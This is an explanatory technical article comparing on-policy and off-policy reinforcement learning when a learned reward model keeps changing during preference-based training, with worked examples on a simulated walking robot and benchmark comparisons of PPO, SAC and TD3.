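# On-policy and off-policy reinforcement learning when the reward model changes during training

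## The training loop and the two ways of using experience

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that controls a robot, plays a game or writes text) learns by trial and error which actions bring a high numerical reward. A designer usually writes the function that computes this reward by hand, but for many tasks nobody knows how to do that well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the handwritten function with a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's judgements to score the agent's behaviour. Many systems train the agent and the reward model side by side, so the same behaviour can earn different scores at different points in training. How well an algorithm handles this depends largely on whether it learns only from what the agent has just done (on-policy) or also from a store of older experience (off-policy).

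### A robot that learns to walk

Walker2d, a simulated robot with a torso and two legs, is a common test for such algorithms. According to *Walker2D*, the reference entry in Gym, a library of simulated tasks, the robot's state at each time step is 17 numbers, and an action is six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the joint torques. An episode, or attempt, lasts 1,000 steps by default, according to Farama, the foundation that now maintains the library.

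The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. In current systems, it is a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the network's weights so that actions that lead to high reward become more probable.

The reward for a single step is a poor guide to how good an action was. A robot that throws itself forward covers ground quickly for a moment and then lies on the floor. Algorithms therefore maximise the return, which adds up all the rewards from a given step onward and gives later ones less weight:

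$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a dive that earns 3 per step for ten steps and nothing afterwards has a return of about 29, while a steady walk that earns 1 per step for the whole episode has a return of almost 100.

Waiting until the end of every episode to learn the return would be slow, so most algorithms train another network, the critic, to estimate it in advance. Some critics estimate it from the state alone, written V(s), and others from a state and an action, written Q(s, a). The critic usually learns by bootstrapping, which means that its training target for one state is the reward just received plus its own discounted estimate for the next state. If the robot earns 1 and the critic's estimate for the next state is 90, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 90 = 90.1.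 This saves a lot of waiting, but it also makes the critic's new estimates depend on its old ones.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

In preference learning the agent has no handwritten reward to learn from. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built the loop that many later systems follow in one form or another. For the walker it runs like this:

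1. The robot acts under its current policy, and the system records the states and actions.
2. The system cuts pairs of short clips from the recordings and shows them to a person, who picks the better one, calls a tie or declares the two impossible to compare. In the 2017 experiments a clip lasted one to two seconds.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.
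4. The reward model scores the robot's steps, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the return computed from those scores. Then the robot acts again.

People judge only a small part of what the agent does, less than 1% of its interactions in the 2017 work. The reward model scores the rest.

Christiano and colleagues ran these steps as separate, simultaneous processes that passed clips, labels and new reward-model weights to one another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a generic version that alternates between learning the reward and training the agent. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) also collected labels in sessions at fixed intervals in *PEBBLE*. The reward can change at any moment when the steps run simultaneously, whereas with sessions it stays fixed for a while and then changes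 abruptly.

A comparison tells the system which clip is better but attaches no number to either. To get from one to the other, these systems use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests. It works like the Elo rating in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Write $R_A$ for the sum of the scores that the reward model $\hat r$ gives to the steps of clip A, and $R_B$ for the same sum over clip B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

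$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Suppose the walker takes two clean steps in clip A and scores 2.0 in total, while in clip B it staggers and scores 1.2. The gap is 0.8, and the formula gives 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.69, so the reward model predicts that people will choose clip A about 69% of the time.

The refit in step 3 lowers the cross-entropy loss, summed over every stored comparison:

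$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \big[\, \mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\big]$$

Here μ represents the person's answer, with all its weight on A if they chose A, all on B if they chose B, and half on each for a tie. If the person picks the clean steps, this pair contributes −log 0.69, about 0.37. If the person picks the stagger, against the model's prediction, the pair contributes −log 0.31, about 1.17, and the refit pulls the two scores strongly towards each other. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula to assume a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people make some mistakes however obvious the better clip is. This changes the 0.69 to 0.67.

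The formula uses only the difference between the two clips' total scores, so adding 0.1 to the score of every step doesn't change any prediction for clips of equal length. But it does change what the critic has to learn. With γ = 0.99, an extra 0.1 per step adds about 10 to the return of a long walk. Two reward models can therefore make the same prediction for every comparison and still give the critic quite different returns to learn. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by normalizing the rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation.

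### Why the same behaviour earns a different score later

The reward model changes because new labels arrive and because the agent keeps doing things the reward model has no labels for. Early in training the walker mostly falls over, so people compare falls, and the reward model might learn little more from their choices than that a high torso is good. Later the policy finds a way to shuffle on the knees with the torso upright. No label covers kneeling, so the reward model extrapolates and gives the shuffle, say, 0.8 per step. Labelers then see clips of the shuffle and prefer proper steps, and after the next refit the same movement earns 0.1. Scores for movements that nobody compared can also shift, because one network with shared weights produces all the scores.

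This reward is non-stationary, meaning that the same behaviour can get different scores at different times. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this breaks standard reinforcement learning's assumption that the reward function is fixed, and they suggest learning rates that never shrink to zero so that the agent can keep adapting. Freezing the reward model after the first batch of labels would remove the problem, but Christiano and colleagues tried that and got a worse reward. They did request labels less often as training went on, roughly halving the rate when the elapsed time doubled, but some labels still arrive until the end, so the reward keeps changing.

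People's preferences can also drift through new information or social change, and *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) studies that case. But refitting a reward model changes its scores even when everyone's preferences stay the same.

The physics of the simulation, meanwhile, does not change. The same torques applied in the same posture lead to the same next posture in the first hour of training and in the last. A transition, one recorded step of experience, typically holds the state, the action, the next state and the reward. When the reward model changes, only the recorded reward goes out of date.

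### Fresh experience and stored experience

An on-policy algorithm learns only from experience generated by the current policy or one very close to it. The walker moves for a while, and the algorithm updates the policy on that batch of experience, then discards the batch. OpenAI's *Part 2*, the chapter on kinds of algorithms in a 2018 teaching course, gives A2C (advantage actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimization) as the standard examples. Both adjust the policy directly. Language models are usually trained the same way, with each complete response as one rollout. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)*, a textbook, describes PPO and its relatives as updating on recently generated samples instead of stored ones.

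An off-policy algorithm can also learn from experience generated by other policies, including much older versions of the same agent. It stores past transitions in a replay buffer and samples from it at random to train. DQN (deep Q-network), known for playing Atari games, and SAC (soft actor-critic), common in robotics, both work this way and use a Q(s, a) critic. A buffer of a million transitions would hold a thousand full episodes of the walker. If the reward model changed every 20,000 steps and the system stored each reward when it was computed, the rewards in that buffer would come from about fifty successive reward models.

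SAC's rule for training its critic, as Lee and colleagues write it, has a place for each way in which this material can be old. The critic minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s',r)\sim\mathcal{B}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \bar V(s')\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the replay buffer and $\bar V(s')$ is the value of the next state according to a slightly delayed copy of the critic itself, with a bonus for keeping the policy's actions varied.

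A stale sample is experience collected by an older policy. After the walker has learned to stay upright, for example, the buffer still contains its early falls. For an off-policy critic, the main drawback is that these falls are less relevant to the current policy, since the data on how the torques changed the robot's posture is still correct.

A stale label is a stored reward *r* that an older reward model computed. The 0.8 for the knee shuffle stays in the buffer even after the current model scores the same transition 0.1. Every time the algorithm draws that transition, it trains the critic on a score that is now wrong.

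A stale critic is one whose estimates still reflect an older reward model. For example, it may still assign a high value to a kneeling posture because the older model rewarded kneeling. Correcting the reward labels does not immediately correct the critic, because its training target also includes its own earlier estimate, the $\bar V(s')$ term in the formula. On-policy methods can have this problem too. A2C and PPO discard their transitions, but they keep the critic network from one batch to the next.

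*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), which describes a system that learns which causal experiments to run, gives an extreme example of a critic falling behind. The rewards shrink steadily during training to about one five-hundredth of their initial size. A critic fitted early would therefore overestimate late values about five-hundredfold, and the paper reports large errors even with frequent updates. Preference learning with rescaled rewards should not produce anything so drastic, but the example isolates the critic's problem because the ranking of the actions stays the same. *Dual-Force* (2025), which trains on a fixed dataset, similarly reports that repeatedly fitting a value function to a changing reward, often with a single training step per change, can destabilise the whole procedure.

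### Steps, labels and computation

People who call an algorithm "sample-inefficient" may mean that it uses too many environment steps, too many preference labels or too much computation. In the strict sense, sample efficiency is performance per environment step, which is one step of the walker or one response that a language model generates. Feedback efficiency is performance per preference label, and Lee and colleagues treat it as a separate goal.

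Which of these drawbacks matters more depends on the setting. On a physical robot, steps take hours and wear out the joints. In a simulator they use only processor time, so an algorithm that wastes steps may still be the cheaper choice. For a language model, the environment is little more than the model's own text generation, and wasted samples add to the computing bill.

Christiano and colleagues put prices on two of the three. One Atari run took about a day on a rented machine and cost roughly $25, while 5,000 labels took about five hours of work and cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage. An algorithm that needed no labels would have cut the total cost by only about three fifths, which is why they saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of labels further. Four years later, Lee and colleagues called human feedback very expensive. Both can be right, since few labels cost less than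 minimum-wage judgements of game clips.

Lee and colleagues also argue that an algorithm that wastes steps burdens human labelers. But extra steps don't necessarily add to that burden, because the designers decide how many labels to collect, and a simulator can run for a million more steps without anyone watching. The burden grows if a slower algorithm produces more partly learned gaits that people have to judge, or if people must stay available until the run ends.

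An on-policy agent discards its experience, along with the outdated rewards, but needs fresh steps for each new batch of updates. An off-policy agent needs fewer steps because it learns from each one many times. Unless the system recomputes the stored rewards, however, it also keeps learning from scores that the current reward model would no longer give. On-policy methods tolerate a changing reward better, but it can still cause them problems. The critic's estimates may still reflect the old reward, and a policy that has already settled on one gait may hardly try the alternatives that score higher under the new reward.

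## Why on-policy methods need so much fresh experience

On-policy algorithms discard their experience because they improve the policy using the policy gradient, which is an average over what the current policy does. Each update changes the policy, so the data used for one update is already slightly wrong for the next. Off-policy algorithms such as DQN and SAC use a formula that doesn't depend on which policy collected the data.

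### The policy gradient

Write θ for the weights of the policy network and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that it chooses action *a* in state *s*. Training should raise the average return over all the rollouts τ that the policy might produce:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)$$

A change in the weights doesn't alter the return of any particular rollout, only how probable that rollout is. Since $\nabla P = P\, \nabla \log P$, the gradient is again an average over rollouts:

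$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)$$

The probability of a rollout is a long product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities with which the physics leads from one state to the next. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the physics terms drop out of the gradient because they don't contain θ. An action also cannot affect rewards that came before it, so each action needs only the return $R_t$ from its own step onward. This leaves the form that algorithms use in practice:

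$$\nabla J(\theta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R_t\Big]$$

The term $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more probable, so the formula makes every action more probable in proportion to the return that followed it. It doesn't require knowledge of the environment's dynamics, but the subscript on the average means that the rollouts must come from the policy with its current weights.

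A two-action example shows what goes wrong without fresh experience. Suppose that at one moment the walker can either step, for a return of 3, or shuffle, for a return of 2. The probability of a step is p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is the policy's only weight. Then ∇ log π is 1 − p for a step and −p for a shuffle, and the true gradient is p(1 − p) × (3 − 2). At p = 0.5, a large batch contains equal numbers of both actions, and the estimate is 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.25, which matches the true gradient.

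Now suppose a few updates have raised p to 0.7 and the algorithm uses the same batch again. The batch still contains half steps and half shuffles, so the estimate becomes 0.5 × 0.3 × 3 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 2 = −0.25, while the true value is +0.21. Reusing the batch therefore trains the walker to shuffle more, although stepping is better. This happens because the batch contains far more shuffles than the current policy would produce, and each has a positive return.

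### From REINFORCE to PPO

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, applies the formula directly. It runs the policy for whole episodes, computes the returns, makes one update and discards the episodes. Its estimates are very noisy because the return after an action also depends on everything the robot does afterwards. A good step in the first second gets a low return if the robot trips in the tenth, and only averaging over many episodes cancels out such accidents.

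A2C reduces the noise with a critic. It replaces the return by the advantage, which measures how much better things went than the critic's estimate V(s) had led one to expect. Over a segment that ends at step T, the estimate is

$$\hat A_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} V(s_T) - V(s_t)$$

If a one-step segment has a reward of 1, and the critic's value V is 89 before the step and 92 after it, the advantage is 1 + 0.99 × 92 − 89, or about 3.1. On fresh data, subtracting V(s) does not change the average gradient. In the two-action example, the critic's value would be 2.5 and the advantages +0.5 and −0.5, so the gradient would still be 0.25. The critic also estimates the return from the rest of the episode, so A2C can update after a short segment. It makes one update with each batch, then collects another.

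With advantages, a second pass over old data fails in a different way. The batch collected at p = 0.5 gives a gradient of 0.25 however far p has moved since, while the true gradient shrinks to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Repeated updates on that batch therefore stay the same size when they should shrink. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports that, in practice, taking several steps on the same rollouts often led to "destructively large policy updates".

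TRPO (trust region policy optimization) was an earlier answer to the problem. It multiplies each advantage by the ratio between the action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that collected the batch,

$$w_t = \pi_\text{new}(a_t \mid s_t) \,/\, \pi_\text{old}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

and maximises the average of $w_t \hat A_t$ under a constraint. The two policies may differ by no more than a fixed amount, which TRPO measures with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This works, but the constraint calls for fairly elaborate optimization.

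PPO gets a similar effect from a simpler objective:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(w_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is usually 0.2. When the walker's probability of stepping rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the ratio for a step reaches 1.2 and the ratio for a shuffle falls to 0.8. Both ratios are then at their limits. The policy can still move past them, but doing so brings no further gain on this batch. If an update makes the good action less probable, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient still pushes the policy back toward that action.

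Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million steps on each. They rescaled the scores so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without the clip, the average was −0.39 because the policy ended up far worse than random on one task.

The clip lets PPO make several passes over a batch. On the robot tasks, it collected 2,048 steps and went over them ten times. It made three passes on Atari games and fifteen on a harder set of humanoid tasks. This is still little reuse, because a million-step run on the robot tasks consists of about 490 batches, and PPO discards each one after its ten passes. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO on 49 Atari games with A2C and with ACER, an actor-critic method that has a replay buffer. Averaged over all of training, PPO scored best on 30 games, ACER on 18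 and A2C on one. In the last hundred episodes, ACER led on 28 and PPO on 19.

### What importance weights cost

The ratio $w_t$ is an importance weight, which in principle makes data from any policy usable, as long as that policy sometimes takes every action the new policy might take. In the two-action example at p = 0.6, reweighting the old batch gives 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.4 × 3 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.24, which is the true gradient.

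A rollout's weight is the product of the weights of all its decisions. Suppose a rollout has 100 choices between two actions, with a weight of 1.2 for each choice of the newly favoured action and 0.8 for each choice of the other. A rollout with fifty of each has a weight of 1.2^50 × 0.8^50, or 0.13. One with sixty of the newly favoured action has a weight of 7.5, nearly sixty times as much. A few rollouts that happen to have large weights therefore dominate the average.

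The mean squared weight measures how bad this gets. For one decision it is

$$0.5 \times 1.2^2 + 0.5 \times 0.8^2 = 1.04$$

and for independent decisions it multiplies, giving 1.04^25 ≈ 2.7 over 25 steps and 1.04^100 ≈ 50 over 100. Because the weights average 1, dividing the number of rollouts by this figure gives the effective sample size, roughly the number of fresh rollouts that would be equally informative. A thousand old rollouts of 100 steps are therefore worth about twenty new ones. Over a full walker episode of 1,000 steps the figure is around 10^17, and all this for a policy that has moved only from 50/50 to 60/40.

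The problem is worse for robots, because each action consists of several decisions. If each of the walker's six torques contributed a factor of 1.04, the mean squared weight would be about 1.27 per step and about 360 after 25 steps. In *FlashSAC*, a paper on faster off-policy training for robots, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call importance weighting impractical in modern robot learning for this reason.

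TRPO and PPO avoid the explosion by using the weight of a single step in place of the product. This weight corrects for how often the new policy chooses an action in a given state, but not for how often it reaches that state. If the policy now walks upright, a batch full of half-fallen postures remains a poor sample even after PPO weights the actions in it. The error is small only while the new policy is close to the one that collected the batch, so PPO cannot reuse a batch for long.

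### Learning from transitions that any policy produced

Q-learning doesn't average over the policy's behaviour. It trains a critic Q(s, a) to estimate the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. For a stored transition, the Bellman target is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar Q(s', a')$$

where $\bar Q$ is a slightly older copy of the critic, the target network. Suppose that early in training the walker stumbled forward, earned 0.5, landed in a balanced posture and then fell over anyway. The current critic values the two actions available in that posture at 60 and 80. The target for the stumble is 0.5 + 0.99 × 80 = 79.7. REINFORCE would have counted the fall against the stumble, whereas Q-learning ignores what the old policy did next. It needs to know only that this action in this state led to this posture and earned this reward, and that remains true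 whoever chose the action, as long as the physics and the reward function stay the same. No importance weight is necessary, since the old policy's probabilities do not appear in the target.

DQN is Q-learning with a neural network as the critic. For an Atari game, it can compare the values of all the joystick moves. A robot's torques are continuous, so they can't all be listed and compared. SAC therefore trains a policy network to find actions with high Q values, and samples the action *a′* in the target from the current policy. It keeps two critics and uses the lower estimate to guard against overestimating Q values. TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) is similar, but its policy is deterministic, so the algorithm adds noise to the actions for exploration.

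An off-policy algorithm must recompute the target each time it draws a transition. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026), an ETH Zurich report on training legged robots with SAC, gives an example involving episodes that a time limit cuts off. Such an episode has no real final state, so the algorithm has to add the value of what would have come next. PPO can calculate this value once because it uses the data immediately and then discards it. If SAC did the same, the stored value would become increasingly inaccurate as the critic and policy changed. Sabatini and colleagues instead store the next state and re-evaluate it each time they draw the transition.

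Strictly, the argument applies only to one-step targets. Sabatini and colleagues use five-step targets because these spread information about rewards faster. Five-step targets include rewards from actions the older policy chose, so the researchers accept a little of that policy's influence in exchange for that speed.

### The price of bootstrapping

Q-learning's target is partly the critic's own estimate of the next state's value, so its errors spread to earlier states. If the critic overestimates the value of one posture by 10, then with γ = 0.99 its estimate for a state ten steps earlier will be about 9 too high. Taking the maximum over actions makes overestimates more likely. If two actions are both worth 50 and the critic estimates them at 45 and 55, the target uses 55.

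A critic that stored a separate value for each state could eventually correct them all. A neural network shares its weights across states, so an update for a common posture also shifts the values of rare ones. Robohub's *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020) shows this with a tree of seven states. The agent rarely reaches the leaves, so training does little to correct their values, and the shared weights distort them further. The values of all the states above depend on these leaf values, so training can match every target closely without bringing the critic any closer to the true values.

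The data in this example comes from the current policy, so fresh experience alone doesn't make Q-learning reliable. A replay buffer doesn't make it reliable either, since Robohub also describes runs that got worse after the policy had come very close to the best possible return. Giving less weight to transitions with unreliable targets raised SAC's success rate by about 50% on average across six robot-manipulation tasks.

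A buffer offers wider coverage. Kim and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to turn a cube for a million steps, then ran the final policy for another million. The buffer from training covered a much broader range of finger movements and cube positions than the final policy's own data, which helps a critic judge actions that the policy has stopped trying. Enlarging the buffer up to 10 million transitions improved training, but a buffer of 50 million slowed it down because the learner sampled recent transitions less often.

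### How often each method uses a transition

An on-policy method uses each transition once per pass over the batch. For an off-policy method, the average number of uses is the number of transitions drawn per update multiplied by the number of updates per new transition. The original DQN drew 32 transitions after every four new steps, so it used each one about eight times on average.

| Method and setting | Average uses per transition |
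|---|---|
| A2C | 1 |
| PPO, Atari (Schulman and colleagues) | 3 |
| PPO, simulated robots (Schulman and colleagues) | 10 |
| DQN, Atari | about 8 |
| SAC variant, one simulated robot (Kim and colleagues) | 512 |
| SAC variant, 1,024 robots in parallel (Kim and colleagues) | 4 |
| SAC, 8,192 robots in parallel (Sabatini and colleagues) | about 8 |

In its classical setting, with a single robot, SAC reuses data far more than any other entry in the table. With thousands of robots running at once, new data arrives so quickly that SAC uses each transition about as often as PPO does, but over a longer period. In the setup of Sabatini and colleagues, PPO made five passes over a batch and then discarded it, while SAC's buffer of five million transitions held the data from about 25 successive rounds. SAC's eight uses of each transition were spread over all those rounds, while the policy kept changing.

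Reuse explains only part of the difference in sample efficiency. PPO's policy gradient indicates only whether an action did better or worse than expected. SAC can differentiate its critic to find which direction to change each torque, and this pathwise gradient is less noisy. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) applied pathwise gradients to on-policy learning and reduced the experience needed, compared with PPO, by enough to make up for its slower updates.

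### PPO, SAC and TD3 on the same number of steps

*Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) introduces a new on-policy algorithm and compares it with PPO, SAC and TD3 on the same tasks, using a fixed, handwritten reward. Each algorithm ran ten times on each task, for a million steps per run. The reported figures are average returns at the end of training.

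| Task | PPO | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,068 | 11,892 | 10,228 |
| Ant | 2,590 | 5,765 | 3,914 |
| Hopper | 2,330 | 3,387 | 2,897 |
| Walker2d | 3,277 | 3,864 | 3,436 |
| Humanoid | 669 | 4,785 | 4,847 |
| BipedalWalker | 252 | −9 | 295 |

On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, SAC's return is almost three times PPO's, and on Humanoid it is seven times as high. On Walker2d, however, the gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the results, and on BipedalWalker SAC learned nothing useful. TRPO, another on-policy method, did much better than PPO on Humanoid, reaching 4,745 after three million steps while PPO reached only 933. SAC achieved about the same return as TRPO in a third of the steps.

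PPO ran with hidden layers of 64 units and the other two with layers of 256, which weakens the comparison. *Effective Reinforcement Learning Control using Conservative Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) found a similar pattern by counting the steps each algorithm took to reach a threshold return. On HalfCheetah, SAC needed 115,000 steps, TD3 135,000 and PPO 950,000. On Walker2d, all three needed between 815,000 and 980,000. So off-policy learning can reduce the number of steps about eightfold on one robot but hardly at all on another.

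The ranking reverses when the methods are compared by running time. In the 2026 benchmark, a run on the non-humanoid tasks took about 16 minutes with PPO, 3.2 hours with TD3 and 5.6 hours with SAC, even though PPO was the only one of the three without a GPU. SAC updates its networks far more often per step than PPO, and in this benchmark those updates took much longer than the simulation.

### When steps are cheap

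Modern simulators run thousands of robots at once on a single graphics card. Suppose PPO needs 100 million steps and one hour to compute its updates, while SAC needs 10 million steps and five hours. In a simulator that runs 100,000 steps per second, PPO finishes in about 1.3 hours and SAC in about 5. At 1,000 steps per second, PPO takes about 29 hours and SAC about 8.

In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared PPO and SAC on 18 simulated control tasks. SAC generally learned from fewer steps, but PPO often reached a good policy in less wall-clock time. PPO used 2,048 environments and SAC only one, the usual configuration for each, so the result reflects common practice more than the algorithms themselves. Sabatini and colleagues gave both algorithms 8,192 environments. After their modifications,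 SAC matched PPO's return on four-legged robots and exceeded it on humanoids, but still took longer. They attribute this to larger networks, more updates and a lower learning rate, and doubt that further work can easily remove the gap.

Some off-policy methods have trained faster than PPO on some tasks. *FastTD3* (2025) trained humanoids in parallel simulation faster than PPO, and solved a range of tasks in under three hours on one graphics card. Kim and colleagues cut the number of updates to two per 1,024 new transitions and used larger networks to compensate. Their humanoid learned to walk on flat ground in about 20 minutes, compared with three hours using PPO, and to climb stairs in about four hours, compared with nearly twenty. They were testing their own method, however, and it was only slightly better than PPO on simpler robots with fewer joints.

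Simulating the runner took most of the training time in *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026), which favoured the off-policy methods, TD3 and SAC. They converged in about 12 hours, while PPO took up to 48. PPO's runner was also slower, covering around 60 metres in ten seconds compared with about 100 for the other two. In *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), where a humanoid learned to imitate recorded movements, PPO did best. Over 65 runs per algorithm, it reached a return of about 1,530, compared with 1,260 for SAC and 1,080 for TD3. All three used the same settings file, which may have suited PPO better, but the result shows that off-policy methods don't always end up with the better policy.

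A faster computer does not help a physical robot collect steps any faster. In Sabatini and colleagues' setup, each PPO batch contains 196,608 steps of 0.02 seconds. Thousands of simulated robots can collect that almost immediately, but a single real robot would have to walk for 66 minutes. The full run of 800 batches would take it 36 days without a break.

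## What a change of reward does to each kind of method

The fresh experience that on-policy methods collect helps them when the reward changes. In a task with a single decision, we can work out by hand how the change affects each kind of method.

### One decision under two reward models

An episode starts in a state where the agent can choose L or R. L ends the episode. R leads to a second state, where the only action, F, ends the episode. For the walker, L might be a dive to the ground and R a careful step that allows a second step. The discount factor is 0.9.

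The old reward model gives L a reward of 1 and the other two actions 0, so an agent trained on it learns to dive. Labelers reject the dives, and after the next refit the model gives F a reward of 1 and both L and R 0. The return of L falls from 1 to 0, and the return of R rises from 0 to 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

### Stale labels

Suppose the buffer holds 900 old transitions of each kind, all with the old model's rewards, and the system adds new transitions without correcting the old ones. A critic trained on squared error settles on the average of its targets. After *n* new transitions of each kind, its values are

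$$Q(L) = \frac{900}{900+n}, \qquad Q(R) = 0.9 \times \frac{n}{900+n}$$

R ranks higher only when 0.9*n* exceeds 900, which takes more than 1,000 new transitions of each kind, and by then the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones.

This assumes that the agent tries L and R equally often, which an agent trained on the old reward will not do. If it tries R in 5% of episodes, the same arithmetic gives about 4,400 episodes, compared with 2,000 for an even split. If it tries R in 0.1% of episodes, it needs about 30,000. If it always chooses L, the value of L falls towards 0 as correct labels accumulate, but the value of R stays at 0, so it never exceeds the value of L.

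A smaller buffer removes old labels sooner, but it also removes the experience stored with them. If the buffer held 2,700 transitions, an agent that always chooses L would replace all of them after 2,700 episodes, removing the wrong labels but also every record of where R leads.

### What relabelling repairs and what it leaves

To relabel, a system runs the current reward model on the stored states and actions and replaces the old rewards. This works because the reward model takes only the state and the action as input, and the stored next state is still correct. In the example, all 2,700 rewards are right immediately, and the 900 old R transitions now lead to a state where the final step earns 1, so the agent can learn this without trying R again.

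The critic still has its old values, 1 for L and 0 for R and F. Suppose it now trains in sweeps. Each sweep moves every value a tenth of the way to its target, and all targets use the values from before the sweep:

$$Q(L) \leftarrow 0.9\,Q(L), \qquad Q(F) \leftarrow 0.9\,Q(F) + 0.1, \qquad Q(R) \leftarrow 0.9\,Q(R) + 0.1 \times 0.9\,Q(F)$$

| Sweep | Q(L) | Q(F) | Q(R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
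| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 11 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.83 |

R overtakes L at sweep 12. Until then, an agent that follows the critic keeps diving, although every label in its buffer is correct.

L and F end the episode, so their targets are the new rewards, and every sweep corrects their values. The target for R depends on the critic's value for F, so replaying the R transition alone a thousand times would leave R's value at 0. The upper states in Robohub's tree example had the same problem, and updating the last states first solved it. That update order wouldn't change the result here, because the small step size causes most of the delay.

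The critic takes longer to adjust when the reward is more steps away. If ten steps followed R instead of one, with a reward only for the last, R would not overtake L until sweep 52. A real critic trains on random samples with a delayed target network and shared weights, so these counts don't predict how long the walker's critic would take. But a real critic also takes time to pass a new reward back to the actions that lead to it.

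Work on imitation learning suggests that correct reward labels aren't always enough for stable training. In GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), the agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. A discriminator network learns to tell the agent's steps from the expert's, and the agent earns more reward the better it fools the discriminator. The discriminator trains alongside the agent, so the reward keeps changing. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied a version that recomputes the reward for each transition drawn from the replay buffer. Training was still unstable and very sensitive to its settings. In their experiments it worked only with a penalty that kept the reward smooth, so that a small change in state or action could not change the reward much. Their analysis shows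 that without such a limit, sharp differences in the reward can grow as bootstrapping passes them back through the critic.

The need for the penalty may depend on the task. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents with different settings. They got excellent results on the four easiest robots, including Walker2d, without any explicit penalty of this kind, but the penalty helped on harder tasks.

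### Fresh labels and an old baseline

An on-policy method keeps no old episodes, so it has nothing to relabel. As in the earlier example of stepping and shuffling, p is the probability of R and θ is the policy's only weight. Under the new reward, the gradient with respect to θ is p(1 − p) × 0.9 from the first batch onward, undiluted by old episodes.

The critic's baseline is still old, however. Suppose the policy chooses L with probability 0.95 and the critic values the first state at 0.95, which was right under the old reward. The returns are now 0 for L and 0.9 for R, so both advantages are negative, −0.95 and −0.05. An episode with R therefore makes R slightly less probable, although R is now the better choice. Episodes with L make R more probable, and there are far more of them. The average gradient is

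$$0.05 \times 0.95 \times (-0.05) + 0.95 \times (-0.05) \times (-0.95) \approx 0.043$$

This equals 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.9, the true gradient. A stale baseline therefore introduces no bias as long as the advantage uses the complete return. It can increase or reduce the noise. Here it helps, because even a batch containing only L pushes the policy away from L.

Bootstrapping introduces bias. If the algorithm bootstraps after one step, it estimates the return of R as 0 plus 0.9 times the critic's value for the second state, which is still 0. R therefore looks no better than L, and the average gradient is zero. The gradient grows only as the critic learns about the second state, which the agent visits only when it chooses R. An on-policy critic discards the data from those visits after one batch.

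Many PPO systems use generalized advantage estimation, which blends short and long estimates through a parameter λ. At λ = 0.95, the estimated difference between R and L is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 instead of 0.9, so most of the bias disappears. The more real rewards an on-policy method uses before relying on the critic, the less a stale critic biases its estimates.

### Why entropy matters more when the reward changes

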